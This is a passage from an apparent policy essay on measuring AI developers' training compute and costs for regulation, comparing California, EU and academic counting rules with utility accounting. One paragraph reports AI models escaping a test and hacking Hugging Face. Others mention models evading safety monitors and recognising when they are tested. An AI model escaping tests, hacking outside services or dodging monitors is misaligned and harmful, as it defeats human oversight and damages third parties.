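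Several utility rules would carry over fairly directly to AI developers. A developer could divide the pay of researchers who work on both safety and capabilities between accounts according to their time. If nobody records the hours, a utility may base the division on a study of a representative period, and an AI developer could do the same. A regulator could also rule on doubtful cases, such as research that makes a model both safer and more useful, and publish the rulings so that other companies follow them.

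Transactions within a corporate group would need special rules. Google DeepMind uses chips that belong to its parent company, so the group can choose what to charge it for them, if anything. Large utilities must be able to produce statements of all their transactions with affiliated companies. FERC's *Financial Accounting, Reporting and Records Retention Requirements* (2006) set out separate uniform accounts for the central service companies that supply utilities in the same group. Similar accounts for a group's computing division would show what the chips cost the group, whatever the developer paid for them.

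The regulator would also have to decide how many years a company could take to write off its chips. At the $40,000 per chip assumed in the first section, spreading the cost over six years instead of four would reduce this developer's reported costs by about $380 million a year if it owned all its chips. Its chip-hours would stay the same, which is a good reason to report both costs and chip-hours.

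Shared clusters would cause the same trouble as the transmission lines. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a month. Customers use 40 percent of its chip-hours, and researchers use the other 60 percent, mostly at night. At the busiest hour, customers need 80 percent of the chips and research gets 20 percent. If the company divides the cost by hours used, research costs $60 million a month. If it divides the cost by use at the busiest hour, arguing that it built the cluster for peak customer demand, research costs $20 million.

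The choice could decide which legal duties apply, because the FRONTIER Act's tiers depend partly on development spending. If this cluster were the developer's only development cost, the developer's spending over 36 months would be $2.16 billion under the first rule and $720 million under the second, on opposite sides of the bill's $1 billion threshold for a "large" developer. The developer would need a rule for dividing the shared cost, and a uniform system of accounts could supply one.

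### The difference that free prices make

Electric utilities report their costs because regulators use those costs to set their prices. AI developers charge whatever customers will pay, so the usual reason for making companies disclose their costs doesn't apply to them.

The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026) describes a utility's position as a bargain in which the state gives a private company a regional monopoly, and the company in return serves everyone and accepts regulated prices. AI developers have no such monopoly. They compete for customers and can lose money, and no commission has to give them a chance to recover their costs. A government would therefore have to justify demanding their accounts on other grounds, presumably public safety.

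FERC's practice gives only limited support for requiring standard accounts without price regulation. According to FERC's *Accounting Matters*, the commission considers its price-setting policies when it designs its accounting rules. It also usually exempts independent power sellers from the uniform accounts once it lets them charge market prices. But when competition grew in wholesale electricity, FERC revised the accounts and Form 1 for the utilities that still had to use them. Standard accounts can remain in use in a partly competitive industry, but mostly for companies whose prices a regulator still controls.

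Because regulators don't set AI companies' prices, AI cost disclosure would also lack the people who do much of the checking in a utility rate case. Factory owners pay lawyers and engineers to examine a utility's filing because a successful challenge lowers their bills. An AI company's customers would gain nothing from proof that it had recorded $100 million of experiments as safety work. Rivals might be interested, but a regulator could hardly show them the confidential accounts. Many states fund an office to represent households in rate cases, and a safety regulator could set up a similar office with the power to question AI developers under oath. Its staff would need to understand both accounting and AI research.

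Penalties would also have to change. A utility commission can refuse to let a company recover a badly documented cost. An AI developer does not recover its costs through a regulator, so it would face no penalty for poor records unless the law imposed fines or made officers personally liable for false figures.

A safety regulator could leave out much of the rate case, such as setting a return for investors or deciding whether a data centre was a wise purchase. It would still need the annual filing, the common definitions, the rules for shared costs and the power to demand the records behind a figure. An AI developer can also run its computing in several countries, while a utility's plant mostly stays in the territory it serves. Bryson (2026) argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that such companies need treaties as well as national regulators. Without an international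 agreement, a developer could keep its most sensitive experiments in a foreign subsidiary whose books an American regulator might struggle to inspect.

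## The case that these figures say too little about danger

Compute totals, allocation reports and standard accounts all record what a developer puts into its models. Sceptics object that danger depends on what the finished models can do. Some argue that laws therefore shouldn't use compute to decide which models need safety checks. Others argue that compute figures give regulators no useful information at all. Recent evidence has badly weakened the case for using compute to trigger checks, but it has done much less to show that the figures are useless.

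### The links between compute and danger

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a well-known early criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that capability also depends on how people use a finished model. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller ones such as Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

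The case for thresholds depends on two effects: more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), and lower loss tends to bring new abilities, some of them dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the effect of compute on loss as fairly smooth and its effect on practical abilities as much less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do arithmetic until the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Danger is even harder to predict because it also depends on safeguards. A company could serve a model behind filters that block misuse or publish its weights for anyone to download, and the training compute would be the same either way.

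### How compute and capability have come apart

OpenAI, for example, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many tests into one scale, and the gain was equal to an average year of progress at the frontier.

Much of the recent improvement came from post-training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and credits nearly all the progress in between to post-training and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when labs turned to reinforcement learning. A broader FLOP count would include post-training, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may not produce the same improvement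 as a FLOP of pre-training, so even an accurate total could be hard to interpret.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs, lowers the compute count further. DistilBERT kept nearly all of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the copy would need only 3 × 10^24, which is below both the American threshold and the European threshold for systemic risk. But BERT was a small model from 2018, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier.

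Developers can also replace some training with extra computation at the time of use. In an example from Ansari, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. Suppose the smaller model has 40 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens. A hundred attempts at a 1,000-token answer then take 8 × 10^15 FLOP, so the compute saved on training would be enough to answer about 12 billion questions this way. Someone with a few thousand hard questions would have no reason to train the larger model. The method works best when a computer can check which attempt succeeded, as it often can in hacking.

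For example, Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, repeated the disclosure the same day.

If McCandlish counted compute as California's law does, those models are not "frontier models" in that state. The law may still cover Anthropic. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a new frontier model. A company could therefore release its most capable model without a report if it had trained that model efficiently enough to stay below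 the threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. The law-journal article cites research suggesting that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. Other estimates put the reduction higher. Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, and the highest figure from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was sixtyfold. The table applies these rates to an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

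| Fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half every nine months | 30 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Fivefold a year | 17 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold a year | 12 months | 10^24 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 |

The sixtyfold figure in the last row is probably too high. After critics said a few models had driven it, the author recalculated it, leaving out one model at a time. Even without Grok 3, the compute needed for one level of capability appeared to fall more than 3,000-fold a year, which looks more like noisy data than a real trend. The slower rates are still a problem for the FRONTIER Act, whose reviews every two years could only raise the thresholds. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall a hundredfold between reviews to keep covering models with the same capability.

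Defenders of thresholds reply that leading developers usually reach dangerous abilities first, with very large training runs. Others can then prepare defences before cheaper models catch up. The middle column shows roughly how long they would have.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter but not as the only basis for choosing precautions. The law-journal article takes much the same position. It points out that training an advanced model requires compute, and that developers can estimate the amount in advance and regulators can check it afterwards. It adds that systems trained on a larger scale may have new abilities that evaluations miss, so a very large run deserves attention even before anyone has found a specific danger.

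*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.law, requires California to consider three things when updating its definitions: whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first, because a developer can calculate its planned FLOP in minutes. Outsiders find it much harder to determine, since their estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30.

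The filter does remove many models that need no special attention. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models believed or suspected to exceed 10^25 FLOP had 55 entries, compared with more than 3,700 in its full database today. Besides leading models, the list included the oil company Aramco's Metabrain, which Epoch AI estimates used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If such a model is harmless, an official can find that out with a few tests, so flagging it wastes little effort.

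Epoch's list can't show that compute predicts capability, because Epoch inferred the compute of some entries, including Claude 3 Opus, from test scores. The list shows that a threshold can exempt thousands of small models, but the models it misses matter more, and a threshold of 10^26 operations apparently missed some of the best models of 2026.

Compute figures are still useful as information, even when a model falls below a regulatory threshold. Suppose a company reports 10^26 FLOP for one model and 5 × 10^25 for a clearly better model a year later. The newer model falls below a threshold of 10^26. But a regulator who sees both totals, along with test results, learns that the company now needs less than half as much compute for the same performance. That would be a good reason to examine the company more closely.

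Sceptics also need compute figures to make their argument, because they cannot show that compute has become a poor guide to capability without knowing how much compute the models used.

### Whom a lower threshold would reach

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would catch more of the efficient models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks it would catch far too many companies. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance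 more easily than small ones, so the rules might help the companies they were meant to restrain.

Sacks is right that small companies could reach 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier and $2.74 an hour, such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours and costs $19 million, which many start-ups could raise. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of the same problem at a higher threshold, because better computing technology and continued investment could bring more developers over the state's 10^26 FLOP line.

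The hundredfold gap is more doubtful. If McCandlish is right about most of the year's Claude models, they exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by less than a factor of ten.

A financial condition would answer most of the objection. Anthropic's June framework included one, so a start-up with a single $19 million run would have had no duties under it. In 2025, a California committee added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Sacks could still fairly ask whether later versions of a bill would keep such a condition, and whether inflation and growth would gradually weaken it.

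The burden also depends on what a rule requires. A developer already knows how many parameters and tokens it used, so reporting its total training compute costs almost nothing. Independent tests, yearly audits and a detailed log of every job cost much more. Sacks's objection is therefore strong when a low threshold triggers these expensive duties, but weak when developers only have to fill in a short disclosure form.

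### The proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI has suggested replacing or supplementing compute with a measure of the finished model's skill. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by how well they predict text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

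To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training. For each token, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over T tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × the sum of ln(probability of each actual next token)

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where a lower number means better prediction. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the three figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent.

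Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the rule that Pachocki would build on this. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Unlike a FLOP threshold, this limit would account for better pre-training methods, because a more efficient run would reach it with less compute.

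Kaplan released Anthropic's own curve in reply and objected to basing a limit on loss (the same measure as log-perplexity). Faisal reports the figures behind the objection, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
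| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by 22 points although their losses are almost identical. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most.

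Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could also push companies towards smaller pre-trained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Companies might game the limit too, for instance by stopping pre-training just short of it and continuing much the same work under the name of post-training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the overall capability of the best open models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a cap forced companies to concentrate on post-training. Halving the speed would be a substantial achievement for someone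 who wants to slow AI, but it would not reliably keep models below a dangerous level.

Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170, the one that divides it into 1,300 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,800 averages 0.65. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same test passages. Kaplan notes that, for now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

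Both companies' loss figures would be more informative beside their compute totals. If a developer reached the same loss with half the FLOP, a regulator would need both figures to tell that its pre-training had become twice as efficient.

### Tests, incident reports and rules for whole companies

Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with three measures: a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would check these measures, which are much closer to what a safety regulator cares about than a FLOP count is.

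A company can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, but it can test the model only after training at least an early version. Tests may also become less reliable. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognising when people are testing them.

A test result also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. If a model completes a dangerous task on 3 percent of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 percent. A report that the model "failed" would mean little without the number of attempts or the compute used.

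Incident reports describe real events, but only after they happen and only if they fit the legal definition. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's new safety law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This may be because the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

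Another alternative is to regulate the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with triggers such as a company's spending on AI research. A qualifying company's duties could cover efficient models below any FLOP threshold, models it used only internally, and security for its research methods. California's law partly takes this approach. It defines which developers it covers, but many of its duties still apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP.

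A rule based on spending or revenue would miss a small company that found a much more efficient training method. Such a company might train a dangerous model for $19 million and have no revenue. A law could cover both cases by applying to any company above a financial threshold and to any model above a compute threshold, but Sacks's objection would then apply again to small companies with large models.

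Regulators would still need compute figures under a company-based rule, but a company's total compute and its internal inference would matter more than the FLOP used for its latest model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. A developer could therefore expand its automated research considerably without training a larger model or buying more chips. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how much of the company's compute went to those agents and how much work they did with it.

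## Can every company be made to count the same way?

A regulator can compare two developers' compute totals only if both counted the same activities. The main proposals disagree about which activities to count. Casper and colleagues want developers to count almost all the compute they use on a project. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes counting little beyond the computation that changes the finished model's parameters. The European Commission (2025) chose a rule between the two in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, but they do guide the Commission's enforcement. California's SB 53 answers only a few of the questions about what to count.

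### Seven principles for a broad count

Casper and colleagues' principles each address a particular problem.

| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and technical costs of a project | Developers could make a model look cheap by moving work into whatever a narrow rule leaves out |
| Leave out free, open resources made by others | Often nobody can trace what went into them, and everyone can already use them |
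| Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society | Counting this work could discourage it |
| Accept reasonable estimates | A developer can't know some amounts, such as the compute behind answers it buys from another company |
| Require an itemised report that auditors can check | Developers might abuse estimates and exemptions they never have to justify |
| Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost | Developers could replace one with the other, and an error in one figure could go unnoticed |
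| Update the thresholds and rules often | Training methods change quickly |

The first principle partly responds to 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The guidance counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded versions of a model, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. Erben and colleagues agree with much of the guidance.

The third principle exempts some safety work from the count. Casper and colleagues' examples include training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national-security risks. If such work counted, a developer just below a threshold might do less of it to avoid crossing the threshold. Erben and colleagues object to exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from other training and can itself make a model more capable. The Commission's guidelines exempt tests and red-teaming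 but count refusal training, because it changes the model's parameters.

The dispute over exempting safety work probably matters little for thresholds. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on selected examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of its pre-training compute. Even if all of that had been safety work, exempting it would hardly have changed the total. Safety training that used a lot of reinforcement learning could take a larger share.

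### Failed runs, synthetic data and teachers

**Failed runs and experiments.** Under the Commission's guidelines, developers leave out compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. An abandoned run would normally be left out too, but if engineers later start the final run from its saved parameters, its compute counts. Erben and colleagues would also leave out discarded runs, because they think these advance the field more than any one model. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best. A developer that trained ten versions with equal compute and reported only one would leave out nine-tenths of the compute it used.

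**Synthetic data.** The European rule is stricter here. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. A developer could therefore publish its own synthetic text and leave out the compute that produced it. To address a similar problem with their open-resources exemption, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer should still count anything it released itself within, say, the previous six months.

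Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text. They treat this text like any other dataset because a developer can store it, sell it or train many models on it. They also don't want companies that generate text to report more compute than companies that buy it. Their argument is reasonable, but it conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute.

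When a developer distils a teacher model into a student model, Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train the teacher. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would, but both count some of the compute used to run the teacher. The Commission counts it when the teacher generates private training text. Erben and colleagues count it only when the teacher supplies more specific signals, such as its probabilities for each possible next token.

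In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and then learns from them. A rule that counted only the learning could miss most of the compute. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues count the attempts, and so does the Commission, but the Commission leaves out the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts.

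### Later training and borrowed models

Developers often keep training a model after its release. The Commission treats the large pre-training run and all later work by the same developer as part of one model. If a developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 in each yearly update, the second update takes the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission. Clifford Chance (2025) reports that under earlier drafts, an update that used more than a third of the original compute would have created a distinct model. The final rule stops developers from resetting the count with a large update, but an old model's total may include several years of small improvements.

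A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the new version, as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model that poses systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

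Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it openly, and company B then trains it further with 4 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, B becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk because it used more than a third of A's total (2.7 × 10^25). If B had used only 2 × 10^25 and had known A's figure, it would have stayed below the limit. If it hadn't known the figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would have been eight times lower, and the same 2 × 10^25 would have made it a provider. Companies that build on others' models therefore have a reason to want published compute totals.

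California's law also counts later training, so in the same case B's version is a frontier model, because A and B together used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On a plain reading, neither company meets that definition, so there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

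Casper and colleagues would count only B's 4 × 10^25, because B got the original for free. They would count the whole amount if A and B were formal partners, since they treat partners as a single developer.

Developers can also build one model from the parameters of several. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the training compute of all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the training compute of the largest model, which here gives 10^25 FLOP. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence that this is common.

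### Precision, logs and the permitted error

A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues do the same, because they think a model trained with 16-bit arithmetic differs only slightly in ability from one trained with the same number of 32-bit operations.

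This rule may become harder to apply if developers adopt designs with one-bit parameters, which replace most multiplications with additions. Based on the energy each operation uses, Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the 6ND formula could fall to 0.16 for one such design. The fall would be much smaller under a rule that counts an addition the same as a multiplication.

Developers may estimate the total from the model's design or from hardware use. The hardware method depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is typically 20 to 60 percent for language models, and it can decide whether a model falls above or below a limit. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With an assumed peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just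 above the rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. At 35 percent, it would be 7.6 × 10^22, below the limit.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission lets developers choose either method. This is simpler, but an official may receive a design count from one company and a hardware count from another.

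One cause of the difference is a technique for saving memory. Developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculates all of them, its chips perform about 8N operations per token instead of 6N. Casper and colleagues would count the extra operations because the chips perform them, while the Commission leaves them out.

The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. That margin is wide enough to cover the error from wrongly counting the recalculation, which would make up only a quarter of the reported total. The margin is also reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it limits how precisely developers' totals can be compared. If two developers each report 3 × 10^25 FLOP, their true totals could be 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25, so one may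 have used nearly twice as much compute as the other.

The guidelines also contain two definitions of training compute. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer counts the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. For a model found not to pose that risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributed to updating its parameters. Suppose two developers each use 7 × 10^24 FLOP on parameter updates, and one uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data while the other uses 4 × 10^24. The first stays below the 10^25 threshold and can report 7 × 10^24, while the second must report 1.1 × 10^25. The second appears to have used 57 percent more compute, although the real difference is 22 percent.

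### One model under three rules

The next example keeps the earlier figures for the main run (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP), post-training, experiments and an abandoned run. This time the synthetic text comes from a larger, unreleased teacher model that the developer trained itself. The teacher has 500 billion parameters, and training it on 25 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating 5 trillion tokens for the new model, at 10^12 FLOP per token, took another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

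| Activity | FLOP | California SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 2.4 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training | 4.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Teacher's writing | 5 × 10^24 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Teacher's training | 7.5 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Left out | Counts |
| Small experiments | 1.5 × 10^24 | Not mentioned | Left out | Counts |
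| Abandoned run | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Left out | Counts |
| **Total** | | **2.9 × 10^25** | **3.4 × 10^25** | **1.2 × 10^26** |
| Above 10^25? | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26? | | No | No | Yes |

The California column includes only the items named in the law. A court might decide that synthetic data belongs to the original training run, but that would only raise the total to the Commission's 3.4 × 10^25. All three totals are far above 10^23, so the model counts as general-purpose in Europe, and it also exceeds the European threshold for systemic risk. It exceeds the American threshold only under the broad rule, almost entirely because of the teacher model.

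If the teacher had been another company's free, open model, Casper and colleagues would leave out its training, and their total would fall to 4.7 × 10^25. The difference makes sense if the total measures how much compute the developer used, but not if it measures what the student can do, since the student could be identical in both cases.

The total also depends on the form of distillation. If the teacher supplied its probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens of the main run instead of writing text, its work would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 5 × 10^24, and the Commission's total would rise from 3.4 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25.

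The broad rule gives a better idea of the work behind a distilled model, but developers can use one teacher to train many students. If this teacher trained ten models, each model's total would include the full 7.5 × 10^25. An official who added up the ten totals would count the teacher's compute ten times. Dividing that compute equally among the students would avoid this, but each student's total would then depend on how many others the developer trained.

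### The same project in dollars

Cost depends on all these choices and on the price of a chip-hour. At the useful speed assumed throughout, the main run takes 17 million H100-hours, and the whole project under the broad rule takes 85 million. A developer could price those hours in several ways:

| Basis for the price | Price per hour | Main run | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rent in October 2026 | $2.74 | $46 million | $233 million |
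| Own chips, written off over four years | $1.24 | $21 million | $105 million |
| Own chips, written off over six years | $0.86 | $14 million | $73 million |
| Low price set by a parent company | $0.50 | $8 million | $42 million |

The figures for owned chips assume that each chip costs $40,000 to buy and 10 cents an hour to power, and that it is in constant use. If the chips were idle a fifth of the time and the project were charged for that idle time, its four-year figure would rise from $105 million to about $130 million.

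Suppose a law applied to projects that cost more than $100 million, the figure in SB 1047. If the whole project counted, a developer that wrote off its chips over four years would be covered and one that wrote them off over six would not, even though they bought the same chips and did the same work. A developer that got its chips from a parent company could stay well below the threshold if the parent charged little for them. The whole project at market rent costs 28 times as much as the main run at the parent's price, but uses only five times as many FLOP.

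SB 1047 avoided some of these problems by using average cloud prices, so neither depreciation nor a parent company's prices affected the result. But the price was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to the California State Assembly analysis, so a company could have chosen between transaction prices and much higher advertised rates. A regulator could prevent this by naming one index each quarter. Casper and colleagues' definition of development excludes buying hardware, so a developer that owned its chips would need a market price like this to report any compute cost.

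Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds over cost thresholds, partly because regulators would have to keep adjusting a dollar amount as the price of computation falls. They cite a trend of prices falling by a factor of about 1.35 a year, although H100 rental prices rose in 2026. They also point out that there is no agreement on whether training cost should include salaries and experiments.

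The best-known example of this confusion is the figure of about $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave for its V3 model, released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered the final training run, including a small amount of post-training, but left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said in the same report. Many readers still took it as the full cost of the model and compared it with the billions of dollars American companies were spending on chips and data centres.

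Casper and colleagues call the figure misleadingly low, mainly because it omits the cost of R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. They are right that the project cost more, but R1's cost is difficult to add. DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's own base model, so adding the full cost of both would count the base twice. DeepSeek didn't publish the cost of the excluded research, which may well be larger. Readers misread the figure even though it was clearly defined, and they needed a second figure beside it for the work it left out.

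### What a standard could settle

A regulator could remove many of these differences by choosing a rule. It matters little whether developers count recalculated results, as long as they all do the same, and this also applies to number formats, discarded samples and the attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers already have the records they need to follow such rules. For costs, a regulator could require everyone to use the same rental index and write-off period, and to value chips from a parent company at what the group paid for them.

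Estimates of utilisation will still contain honest errors. A standard could reduce them by requiring companies to report both the design count and the hardware count, and to explain any difference of more than, say, a third. The standard can't do much about answers bought from a closed model, whose compute only the seller knows, unless the seller has to disclose the compute per token.

Some differences in counting would remain under any rule. No formula can show how much of the compute for a shared teacher model or a failed experiment belongs to a particular model, and a rule that set a share would make the totals consistent but no more accurate. People will also still disagree about whether a piece of training served only safety. Developers could report these items on separate lines instead of including them in the total or leaving them out. Using the lines in the table above, a Californian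 official could calculate 2.9 × 10^25 and a European official 3.4 × 10^25 from the same report, and a researcher who preferred the broad rule could calculate 1.2 × 10^26.

Any list of what companies must count will need revision. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to adopt methods that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose, and they recommend reviewing the European threshold twice a year. They would also raise it to 10^26 FLOP, because they expect the current threshold to cover too many older models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026. The separate 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models was still in use in July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If the Commission changes what developers count,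 it should ask them to report under both the old and new rules for a year. Otherwise, an official might mistake a jump in a company's total caused by the new definition for a larger training run.

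## How utilities have gamed their accounts, and what regulators did

American electric utilities have had to keep accounts for almost ninety years, but some have still charged customers for costs they did not owe. Economists predicted early on that regulated firms would buy too much equipment. Auditors, prosecutors and rivals have since found problems in the accounts.

### Why a regulated firm may use too much capital

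Averch and Johnson's *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) models a monopoly whose regulator limits the return it can earn on its capital. Regulators can't measure exactly what return investors need, and a firm that pays investors too little can't raise money, so regulators tend to allow a somewhat higher return than investors need. Each extra dollar of capital then earns the firm more than it costs, so the firm has a reason to buy equipment even when hiring workers would be cheaper.

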